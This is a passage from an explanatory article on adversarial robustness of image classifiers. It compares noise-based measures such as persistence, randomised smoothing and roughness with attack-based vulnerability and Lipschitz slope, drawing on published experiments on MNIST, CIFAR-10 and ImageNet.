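| Convolutional, 2 channels | 95.94% | 0.09 | 3.33 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.36% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 98.96% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.22% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

Adversarial examples are far less persistent than natural images in the convolutional networks, but more persistent in the one-layer networks. Bell and colleagues explain that an attack on such a simple network has to change the image so much that the result is often more stable than a natural image. A persistence of 12 means noise several times as large as the brightness range. That much noise leaves nothing of the digit, so the value mostly reflects how the network labels pure noise.

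If persistence is a good proxy for robustness, natural images should have higher persistence in networks that take a larger distortion to fool. Persistence ranks the five networks without convolutions perfectly but does badly on the convolutional ones. Among those, the two-channel network has the highest persistence but takes the smallest distortion to fool, while the four-channel network has the lowest persistence and takes the largest. The distortions in this group differ little, so the reversal is weak evidence of a negative relationship, but it shows that persistence can't reliably separate similar networks.

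Bell and colleagues also tested two older networks, AlexNet and VGG16, on photographs of goldfinches from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used six attack methods to alter the photographs so that the networks would assign them to one of 28 other classes. On AlexNet, average persistence was 0.0155 for natural images and 0.0049 for adversarial ones. On VGG16, it was 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. In one example, VGG16 labelled an altered goldfinch "indigo bunting". As the noise grew, that label soon lost its lead, briefly to "goldfinch" and then to other classes. For some other images the original label never came back, so adding noise doesn't reliably undo an attack.

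The ImageNet averages look too small compared with the plots, where σ goes up to 2. The tables may list the variance σ² instead of σ. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024), a dissertation that covers the same experiments, gives two versions of the search, one of which returns σ². If the tables do list variances, taking square roots leaves the orderings unchanged but shrinks the gap on VGG16 from about thirteenfold to less than fourfold.

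### The shape of adversarial regions

Low persistence doesn't by itself show that the boundary is curved. An attack designed to make a small change tends to stop just past the boundary, where persistence is low even if the boundary is flat. In the 512-channel digit network, an adversarial example with a persistence of 0.093 would be only about 0.05 beyond the boundary if the boundary were flat, even though the attack moved it an L2 distance of 2.8.

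Persistence is more informative when measured along a line. Bell and colleagues measured it at points on the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to its adversarial copy. Persistence dropped sharply where the line crossed the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, points at equal distances on either side would have the same persistence. From the drop, they infer that the boundary curves so that even on the adversarial side, most of the surrounding space is classified as "goldfinch". Changing γ had little effect along this line but more along a second one, towards "alligator lizard".

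Right beside a smooth boundary, very slight noise pushes almost half of an image's copies to the other side, so true persistence must approach zero as an image nears the boundary from either side. A search that starts at higher noise can overshoot this low value and report a large one almost up to the crossing. The sudden drop is still evidence of curvature, but only at the noise scale the search tried.

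The team also measured the angle at which such lines meet the boundary. They located the crossing point by bisection, scattered 5,000 points around it with σ = 10⁻⁶, and used attacks to move each point across the boundary. The points where these paths crossed the boundary formed a small patch of it, and the direction in which the patch was thinnest approximated the perpendicular. Lines between two test images tended to cross obliquely, while lines to adversarial examples crossed closer to perpendicular but still obliquely. The paper plots the angles but doesn't give averages.

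Bell and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples lie inside cones or other sharply curved regions of the wrong class, while natural images lie outside them. A point inside a narrow cone keeps its label only under very small noise, because larger noise pushes most noisy copies of the point out through the sides. Bell also conjectures that oblique crossings indicate sharp corners, and proposes to test this with artificial wedges of known shape.

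The drop in persistence is better evidence for this picture than the angles are. In 784 dimensions, a line in a random direction typically meets a flat surface at an angle of only about two degrees, so a line between unrelated images can cross the boundary obliquely even where there are no corners. An attack is designed to find a short path across the boundary, which would make its path closer to perpendicular whatever the boundary's shape.

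Bell and colleagues tried to use this idea by training small networks so that their gradients stayed close to a low-dimensional space fitted to the digits, hoping the gradients would meet the boundary at closer to a right angle. Robustness rose slightly, but adversarial training helped much more, and they did not consider the networks robust against PGD.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses noise tolerance to guarantee the robustness of a new classifier. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a classifier g that runs any given network f on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The noise is again normal, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value.

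Suppose that there are two classes and that the winning label has a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then g gives the same label to every image within L2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58, slightly more than the common CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5. A share of 0.7 would give only 0.13. With more classes, the formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the top two labels. The two-class form is still safe to use, because the runner-up can't have more than 1 − p of the votes.

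The proof considers what happens to the cloud of noisy copies when an attacker moves the image by a perturbation δ. The whole cloud moves with it. Nobody knows where the 1% of copies with another label lie, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, on the side towards which the cloud is moving. The share of votes for the original label then falls to

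Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). A network with exactly this arrangement could exist, so p alone can't justify a larger radius. If the boundary of f really is flat, R equals the true distance to it.

The guarantee covers the voting classifier g, not the original network f. The original network may label 99% of the noisy copies "truck" and still label a barely altered picture "stop sign", because a tiny region of wrong labels near the image hardly affects the vote. Measuring p = 0.99 on a network therefore guarantees nothing if the network is then run only once per picture. Likewise, a classifier that votes with noise at an image's 0.7-persistence σ* keeps its label within a distance of 0.52σ*, but the original network has no such guarantee. Even for g, the guarantee means only that the label is stable, and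 a stable label can still be wrong.

In practice p is unknown and has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. A larger sample gives a tighter bound. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the bound on p is about 0.976 and the certified radius drops from 0.58 to 0.49. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 0.57. Even if all 100,000 agree, it is only about 0.95 at this noise level. When the bound doesn't exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Ordinary prediction has a similar rule, which an attacker can exploit by finding a perturbation just inside the radius that nearly ties the vote, making g abstain often.

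The base network must also work on noisy images. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR image has an L2 length of about 14, roughly 24 times the radius certified in the example. A network trained only on clean images may fail completely on such noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for three older forms of smoothing, with perturbation size measured by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. At an L1 radius of 0.5, these methods certified correct labels for 10% to 13% of images when the network was trained without noise, which is close to chance, and for 56% to 70% when it was trained with noise.

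More noise can allow larger certified radii, but it destroys more of the image. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments with σ = 0.25, g had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of images. At radius 3, σ = 1 gave the highest certified accuracy, 12%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

The amount of computation needed for certification remains an objection. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a rival method with deterministic guarantees, puts it at thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. It also argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute. The Laplace-bridged method reduces the computation by using a linear approximation of the network around each image to calculate the effect of the noise. It certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy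 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Robustness curves

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how much noise increases the size of a network's errors. Their method treats the network as a black box, so a tester needs its numerical outputs but not its weights. The tester adds random noise to every input in a test set and computes the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the outputs and the true values. Each new draw of noise gives a slightly different error. The measure θ is the smallest number that satisfies

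P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the error stays at or below θ in at least 95% of draws. Repeated sampling gives an estimate of θ, and a smaller value means a more robust network. The bound holds for random noise on that test set, so it doesn't limit the error an attack can cause.

A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against the noise level. Levene and Harris drew such curves for five datasets, raising σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. On 1,000 MNIST images, the bound reached twice the error without noise at σ = 0.15 when noise affected every pixel, and at σ = 0.46 when each pixel had a 25% chance of receiving noise. These values are not comparable with those of Bell and colleagues or Cohen and colleagues, because Levene and Harris multiply σ by each input feature's standard deviation, so a corner pixel that is black in every image receives no noise.

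The curves closely fit the Gompertz function, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. Levene and Harris suggest using its knee, where the steep rise begins, as the limit of acceptable noise. On MNIST with noise in every pixel, the bound at the knee is 2.8 times the ordinary error, which many users would find too high.

Their ranking of datasets should be read with even more caution, because it removes the vertical scale and compares only the shapes of the curves. It places a network that predicts cancer deaths from the calendar year as the most robust and MNIST as the least. Yet the bound for cancer deaths doubles at σ = 0.05, about a third of the noise level at which the MNIST bound doubles.

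Mean squared error suits networks that predict a number. For classifiers, Levene and Harris replace it with a version of the Brier score. For each image, they square the difference between each class's predicted probability and its correct value (one for the true class, zero for the rest), add up the squares and halve the sum. They then average the results over all images. Like the loss, this score can worsen without any predicted label changing. If a two-class network's probability for the right class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, its score on that image rises from 0.0001 to 0.16.

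A bound on the Brier score does, however, limit the number of wrong labels. If the network mislabels an image, the true class has a probability of at most one half, and the image's own score is at least 0.25. The Brier score averages these, so the error rate can't exceed four times the score. The MNIST network scored 0.0137 without noise. At the noise level where the bound is twice that, at most 11% of labels are wrong in 95% of draws. Whenever noise changes a label, at least one of the old and new labels is wrong. The network mislabels 2.1% of images without noise, so noise changes at most about 13% of labels in those draws.

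## Why rare random errors do not rule out an attack

Decision-function roughness r is a lower bound on prediction-change risk R at the same radius, because an image with any differently labelled point within the radius adds a full count to R but only its label-change rate to r. If q̄ is the average label-change rate of these vulnerable images, then

r = R × q̄.

r and R are therefore close only if almost every point around each vulnerable image has a different label, which would put the image in a tiny, isolated region of its own class. If the boundary is flat, fewer than half of the points around each vulnerable image lie on the other side, so r is less than half of R.

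Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues nevertheless treat r and R as approximately equal in high dimensions, as did the earlier preprint, *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*. Concentration of measure means that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. This justifies sampling the shell instead of the whole ball, but concentration also counts against replacing "some point" with "the average point", because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, including the direction of the nearest boundary.

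### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at L2 distance ρ. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary can cross it with a perturbation only slightly longer than ρ. Whether a random perturbation of length ε crosses it depends only on the component towards the boundary, as with the noise in the persistence search.

We can write the random perturbation as ε times a list u of d numbers, where u has length 1. The squares of the d numbers add up to 1 and no direction is special, so the component of u in any fixed direction has a mean square of 1/d. When d is large, this component is very nearly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The perturbation crosses the boundary if the component exceeds ρ/ε, so the share of the sphere beyond the boundary is about

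Φ(−√d · ρ/ε),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. For a CIFAR image, √d is about 55, so a random perturbation typically moves the image only 1.8% of ε towards the boundary or away from it.

| Distance to the boundary | Share of random points beyond it |
|---|---|
| 0.01ε | 29% |
| 0.02ε | 13% |
| 0.046ε | 0.5% |
| 0.1ε | 1.5 in 100 million |
| 0.2ε | Less than 1 in 10²⁸ |

If the decision boundary is ε/10 from the input, an attack can change the label with a tenth of its budget, but a tester would need about 67 million random points to expect a single label change. With 1,000 points, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing a change only if the boundary is within about 0.05ε of the input. With a million points, this distance increases to only about 0.08ε.

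The gap between random and adversarial perturbations can be larger under the L∞ norm. For a small perturbation, the margin changes by Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the margin's gradient in pixel value i and δᵢ is the change to that value. An attacker can move every value by ε in the harmful direction, which changes the margin by ε Σ|gᵢ|. If each δᵢ is random and uniform between −ε and ε, the typical (root-mean-square) change is ε√(Σgᵢ²/3), because most of the contributions cancel. When all d gradient entries have the same size, the attack changes the margin by √(3d) times as much as a typical random perturbation, or 96 times as much for d = 3,072.

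This ratio depends on how the gradient is spread over the image. It falls to 30 if only 300 pixel values matter, all equally, and to 1.7 if only one matters. Under the L2 norm, it is about 55 however the gradient is spread. Two networks can therefore respond identically to random noise but differ greatly in their vulnerability to L∞ attacks.

### Two overlapping balls

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call the combination of stability under noise and weakness under attack the "paradox of apparent stability". For a flat boundary and noise drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε, they prove that the probability of a label change is at most

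½(1 − ρ²/ε²)^(d/2).

For ρ = ε/10 in 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1 in 10 million. It is nearly seven times the estimate above, but it is a strict upper limit.

This result concerns a single image. To show that the paradox can affect almost all the data at once, they study a model with two classes of points, each confined to a ball of radius 1. The centres are 2h apart, and the decision boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Points need not be evenly distributed within a ball, but their density can nowhere exceed A times that of an even distribution. In d dimensions:

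- The classifier mislabels at most ½A(1 − h²)^(d/2) of the points.
- An attack of length ε, with ε greater than h, succeeds on all but at most ½A(1 − (ε − h)²)^(d/2) of them.
- Random noise from the ball of radius ε leads to a wrong label with probability at most A(1 − (h/(1 + ε))²)^(d/2).

All three expressions shrink exponentially as d grows. When d is large enough, the classifier is therefore almost always right, almost always vulnerable to a small attack and almost never disturbed by noise.

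When points are distributed evenly in 3,072 dimensions and h is 0.05, the two balls overlap almost completely. The classifier still labels 99.7% of points correctly, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre, so few points reach the boundary. For the same reason, nearly every point is only about 0.05 from the boundary, and an attack of length 0.1 succeeds on 99.7% of points. Random noise of the same length raises the error rate only from 0.28% to 0.29%.

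Two further theorems describe attacks in this model. The gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary, so an attacker can easily find the best direction. In high dimensions, a perturbation that pushes one point well past the boundary also pushes most other points of the same class across it.

Sutton and colleagues extend the main results to boundaries that bend, which they describe as flat surfaces with bumps whose slope never exceeds L. The chance that noise crosses such a boundary is still exponentially small, but only for points whose distance from it exceeds L times the noise radius. If L is greater than 1, these points are farther from the boundary than the noise can reach, so crossing is already impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't show that noise is uninformative near a steeply folded boundary.

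The paradox also depends on a gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues remove the gap by using the two halves of a single ball as the classes. A typical point's distance from the boundary and the typical random movement towards it then both shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so the probability of a label change no longer vanishes as d grows. In this model, noise of length 0.1 changes about 3% of labels in any high dimension. A tester using random noise would notice the weakness but underestimate it, because an attack of the same length can change almost every label in 3,072 dimensions.

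### What 2,000 random perturbations revealed

Sutton and colleagues tested the paradox on trained networks. They divided CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and part of GTSRB into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a separate network for each. They also tested two existing networks on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

For each correctly labelled image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and tried 256 step lengths in that direction. They took the shortest step that changed the label as the attack's length. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from balls with radii of one, two, five and ten times that length. An image counted as sensitive to noise if any of the 2,000 changed its label. This test counts images as sensitive much more readily than one based on an average label-change rate.

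The table gives results on images not used for training. For the first three datasets, the figures are medians over several two-class networks. The noise columns give the share of attackable images that were sensitive to noise.

| Dataset | Images an attack changes | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
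| GTSRB | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94% | Almost none | Almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97% | Almost none | Almost none | 1.4% |

Usually, 2,000 random perturbations failed to change the label, even at five times the length of a successful attack. Sutton and colleagues suggest that ImageNet images are more stable under noise because of their larger dimension (150,528 values each).

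These results support the general claim, but noise changed the prediction far more often than it would if the boundary were flat. If the attack's length were the true distance to a flat boundary, at least one of 2,000 noise draws at ten times that length would change the prediction for about 0.003% of CIFAR images. The observed rate was 41%.

The attack probably overstated the distance to the boundary, because it followed only one direction per image. If the boundary were about 60% as far away as the attack suggested, there would be an even chance that at least one of 2,000 random draws crossed it. A bend in the boundary is another possible explanation, since the noise was sometimes very large. For one picture of a cat, noise at ten times the attack's length typically moved each pixel value by 35% of the brightness range, and 83 of the 2,000 noisy copies received the wrong label.

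Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images to test whether this made them harder to attack. Averaged over nine two-class problems, the attack changed the label of 90.0% of correctly labelled test images when training used no noise. With noise of L2 length up to 32, it changed 90.7%, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.7%. With noise of length up to 3.2, accuracy was 92.7%, but the average length of a successful attack fell from 0.91 to 0.51. Training with random noise therefore didn't reliably move the boundary away from the images. The team does not report how often random noise changed these networks' labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether roughness fell while vulnerability remained.

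They also argue that methods that certify robustness with random noise need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true for a tester who searches at random for an adversarial example of the original network, but not for randomised smoothing, which guarantees only the majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Smoothing therefore needs only enough copies to estimate each class's share of the vote.

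### Limits that apply to every classifier

A flat boundary can be close to nearly all the data, so low roughness doesn't imply safety. Some theorems show that, under certain conditions, no classifier can keep its boundary far from most images, whatever the boundary's shape.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator produces the images. It takes a list of k independent standard normal numbers and turns it into a picture. The generator is smooth, in the sense that changing the list by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, then a perturbation of size at most η can change the label of at least

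1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

of them, whatever the classifier. With η = 2L, this share is 83%. If pictures have about the same average length as the lists behind them, that length is about √k. For k = 10,000 and L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is then enough for most pictures, whose typical length is 100.

The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a region with a flat border has the least probability close to its border. The most robust classifier, which is still subject to the bound, therefore has a boundary that is flat in the space of the generator's input lists, although it may be highly curved in the space of images.

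The bound limits stability, which is different from correctness. The perturbed picture in the proof is also one the generator can produce, so its true class may have changed too. The three researchers conclude that if people are robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with many inputs can't be a good model of natural images.

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, avoid assumptions about the data by counting every possible image of a given size. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. For n-by-n images with three colour values per pixel, they prove that a fraction smaller than 2exp(−2c²) of the images in any such class keep their classification under every change to 2 + c√3 · n values. For a CIFAR-sized image and c = 1.5, changing 85 of the 3,072 values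 is enough to move all but about 2% of the images out of the class.

The theorem applies to every way of labelling images, including a person sorting pictures on a screen. No universal bound can be much stronger for changes counted in this way, because a simple classifier that adds up the pixel values and labels each image dark or bright comes within a constant factor of the limit.

Neither theorem explains why networks fail at the radii researchers normally test. For ordinary eight-bit, CIFAR-sized images, the best L2 bound from Dai and Gifford allows a change of length 3.4 for the same 98% of a class, about seven times the common radius of 0.5. Their count also weights every possible image equally, and nearly all possible images look like static. Photographs are such a tiny fraction that they could all be exceptions to the bound.

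### When noise still ranks networks correctly

A proxy only needs to rank networks in the same order as the quantity it replaces. Near a flat boundary, the label-change rate always falls as the distance to it grows. If most boundaries are nearly flat and networks differ mainly in how far away those boundaries are, a network with a lower rate will usually be harder to attack. The 2018 paper on generated images cites earlier, related proofs that, for certain families of classifiers with fixed robustness to random noise, there are adversarial perturbations whose size shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

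A simple calculation shows how this could produce the correlation in the augmentation experiment. Suppose that the images' distances from a flat boundary are spread evenly between zero and some value well above ε/10, with the same density out to ε. Averaging the formula for the share of random points beyond the boundary then gives

r = R / √(2πd),

or about R/139 for CIFAR. If R is between 50% and 90%, like the CIFAR-10 risks under attack in that experiment, r should be between about 0.4% and 0.6%. The measured range was 0.3% to 1%. Risk under attack also includes ordinary errors, and the roughness radius is inferred, so this is only a rough check. Still, it shows that r could be a tiny fraction of R and rank networks well.

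Ranking networks by roughness can fail when their images are distributed differently around the boundary. Suppose that 2% of network A's images are at a distance of 0.01ε and the rest are at 2ε, while all of network B's images are at 0.1ε. With flat boundaries, A has a roughness of about 0.6% and a prediction-change risk of 2%. B has a roughness of almost zero, but an attack can change the label of every image. Roughness wrongly ranks B as more stable because random noise mainly changes the labels of images that are extremely close to the boundary.

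The results from Sutton and colleagues appear to contain a real reversal. The noise radius averages about 6.3 for both their deer–horse network at ten times the attack's length and their aeroplane–truck network at five times, with a similar spread from image to image.

| | Deer–horse | Aeroplane–truck |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable images sensitive to noise | 4.7% | 16.6% |
| Images an attack changes | 99.6% | 73.7% |
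| Average length of a successful attack | 0.63 | 1.25 |

The deer–horse network is more stable under noise, but an attack changes more of its labels with perturbations half as long. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two networks solve different problems and the noise was matched only in its overall size. But the mismatch isn't limited to these two networks. When the noise was scaled to five times the length of each image's own attack, the share of CIFAR-10 images sensitive to it ranged from 0.10% to 16.6% across the 45 networks. These shares would have been nearly equal if every boundary were flat and every attack had found the nearest point on it.

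Curvature could explain part of this variation, because a narrow wedge of another class can reach very close to an image while occupying almost none of the surrounding sphere. Roughness also depends on image size. At 0.01ε from a flat boundary, a CIFAR image changes label under noise 29% of the time, but an ImageNet image with 150,528 values does so only about 0.005% of the time. A tester therefore can't use roughness to compare networks that take images of different sizes.

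### Whether an attack can reach the boundary

In *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, Huang (2026) separates whether a vulnerable region exists from whether an attack can reach it. Huang defines an image's escape energy as the size of the smallest allowed perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary, for a chosen measure of size and set of allowed changes. The vulnerable mass at a given budget is the share of the data whose escape energy is within that budget. If we allow every perturbation within an L2 radius, the vulnerable mass is essentially prediction-change risk, usually restricted to images the network labels correctly.

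In the theory, a small increase t above a given budget adds vulnerable mass in proportion to t^γ, where the exponent γ depends on the local geometry. Ordinarily, the margin falls steadily as one moves through the data towards the boundary, and γ is 1, as it is when distances are evenly spread. Where the boundary only grazes the data, γ can differ. If it is ½, for example, quadrupling t only doubles the added mass. When two networks have different exponents, the number of images very close to the boundary is a poor guide to the number slightly farther away.

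Whether an attack succeeds is a separate question, because it depends on the information available as the attack proceeds. PGD uses the gradient at each step, whereas an attacker without access to the weights may have only the network's outputs. Huang compares this to the difference between whether a problem has a solution and whether a particular procedure can find it.

Random noise can be treated as an attack that uses no information about the network. Low roughness shows that this attack rarely succeeds, and low risk under PGD shows that a much better-informed attack rarely succeeds. Neither shows that the vulnerable mass is small. A network with uninformative gradients can do well on both tests even if its decision boundary is close to most images, so low roughness and low PGD risk together are weak evidence of safety. Stronger evidence would come from testing attacks that don't rely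 on gradients, or from a proof that covers every point within the radius.

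## Slope and curvature near the image

A proof that covers every point within the radius can use two numbers, the margin at the image and the maximum rate at which the margin changes nearby. If the margin is m at the image and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at distance t it is at least m − Lt. This is positive when t is less than m/L, so the label cannot change within that distance. With m = 4 and L = 20, the label stays the same at distances below 0.2.

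L, the local Lipschitz constant of the margin, has to hold over the whole region in question. If a tester has established L = 20 only for points within 0.1 of the image, the proof covers only perturbations up to 0.1, even though m/L is 0.2.

### Slope means nothing without the margin

If we multiply all of a network's scores by ten, the highest score is still the highest, so no label changes. The margin in the example rises from 4 to 40 and the slope from 20 to 200, but the safe distance is still 0.2. A tester who compared the original and scaled networks by slope alone would call the scaled network ten times rougher.

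The margin is just as uninformative without the slope. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at an image while its local Lipschitz constant is also arbitrarily large. The theorem doesn't show that training often produces such classifiers, but it does show that confidence alone doesn't establish stability.

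With more than two classes, the runner-up doesn't always set the safe distance. Suppose "truck" leads "car" by 4 with a slope of 20, and leads "ship" by 6 with a slope of 60. The safe distance is 4/20 = 0.2 for "car" but only 6/60 = 0.1 for "ship", so the image's safe distance is 0.1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the general rule, which is to divide the lead over each other class by its slope and take the smallest result.

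According to the review, the slope at a point is the Euclidean length of the gradient for an L2 radius, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an L∞ radius. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR gradient equal 0.01, the slope is about 0.55 for L2 and 31 for L∞.

### Searching for the steepest slope

According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), computing the exact local constant L is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for a large network. Testers therefore either prove an upper bound on L or search for a steep place near the image and report the slope they find there.

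Overestimating the constant L makes the safe distance too small, but underestimating it can make the distance unsafe. Suppose the true constant is 20 and the margin is 4, which gives a safe distance of 0.2. A proof that L ≤ 200 gives 0.02, which is valid but needlessly small. A search that finds nothing steeper than 10 suggests 0.4, twice the distance that the true constant gives. A searched value guarantees nothing because the search may have missed a steeper place, so the value is only a lower bound on the true constant.

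Upper bounds can be very loose. One simple method takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiplies these factors together, as if the worst directions of all the layers lined up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this product as arbitrarily loose. Tighter methods take much more computation.

CLEVER, an estimator that the 2026 review describes, computes gradients at random points around the image and uses extreme-value statistics to extrapolate from the largest sampled gradients to the maximum. Like a label-change rate, it can miss a steep region that occupies very little of the neighbourhood, because the extrapolation has no gradients from that region if none of the random points fall inside it.

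Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, instead used a search much like PGD. For n images, they estimated

(1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞,

where f lists the network's outputs for all classes, x′ ranges over the points within L∞ distance ε of the image xᵢ, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. The search takes ten steps of length ε/5, each in the direction that raises the ratio fastest. The result is a total change in output per unit of distance, averaged over images. It doesn't involve the margin.

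### Do smoother networks resist attack?

Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether robustness must reduce accuracy, and first measured how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in L∞ distance, almost seven times the usual perturbation radius of 0.031 (8/255). In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gap is 0.094 after excluding three duplicate or very noisy images. In MNIST, the gap is 0.737 and the usual radius is 0.1.

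If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and also keep its predictions unchanged under any perturbation smaller than r. The proof constructs one that scores each class by the image's distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. An image's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score.

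The construction needs the location of every possible image of each class. If those locations are measured only from a training set, it guarantees stability around the training images but not accuracy on new ones. It is compatible with the theorems that limit every classifier, because those theorems make different assumptions about how images are distributed.

The researchers then trained networks in several ways and used ten-step PGD to measure their slope and robust accuracy. Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss. Locally linear regularisation penalises departures of the loss from a straight line. Robust self-training adds the loss under attack, weighted by λ, to the ordinary loss. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy, with weight β. The researchers attacked images from Restricted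 ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes, at a radius of 0.005.

| Training | CIFAR-10 slope | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet slope | Restricted ImageNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Locally linear regularisation | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.6% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.7 | 39.6% | 452 | 79.2% |
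| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.2 | 40.9% | 355 | 79.7% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 41.8% | 394 | 81.4% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 46.6% | 397 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoothness and robust accuracy mostly go together, with diminishing returns. This fits the table as a whole, but most of the agreement comes from the difference between networks trained on attacked images and networks that were not. Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between low slope and high robust accuracy is 0.69. Among the seven trained on attacked images, it is 0.11. The corresponding figures for Restricted ImageNet are 0.76 and 0.39. Seven networks are too few for a precise estimate, but slope is clearly of little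 use here for ranking the networks a buyer would choose between.

For some pairs of models, slope is a very poor guide to robust accuracy. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have nearly the same slope on CIFAR-10, but their robust accuracies are 21% and 44% respectively. On Restricted ImageNet, the same TRADES setting has more than twice the slope of gradient regularisation, yet its robust accuracy is 18 points higher.

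On MNIST, lower slope eventually came with lower robust accuracy in a small network. Raising β from 3 to 6 cut its slope from 7.83 to 2.87, but robust accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7% and clean accuracy from 99.0% to 97.5%. In a larger network, the same change lowered the slope from 2.14 to 1.36 and slightly raised robust accuracy, from 98.5% to 98.7%. The small network probably lacked the capacity to be that smooth and still separate the digits. About half of its loss in robust accuracy consisted of extra mistakes on unaltered images.

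Omitting the margin could explain many of these failures. With a slope of 13.1, the outputs can change by about 0.4 within a radius of 0.031. That change is harmless if the margin is 2 but may cause a misclassification if the margin is 0.2. A penalty that flattens the outputs can also shrink both the slope and the margin. Dividing each image's margin by its own slope before averaging would remove this ambiguity.

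Poor generalisation is another cause. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images, 50 points higher than on test images. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout lowered the slope to 8.1 and raised robust accuracy to 52.3%, but with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the slope rose from 26.2 to 31.6 and robust accuracy hardly changed.

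More recent work has replaced the search with proven bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant and compares them with the share of successful attacks at the same radius, for one conventionally trained network and one trained for robustness. The network with the lower bounds also failed less often. This is again the easy comparison between two kinds of training, so it doesn't show whether slope can rank robust networks.

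### How a boundary bends

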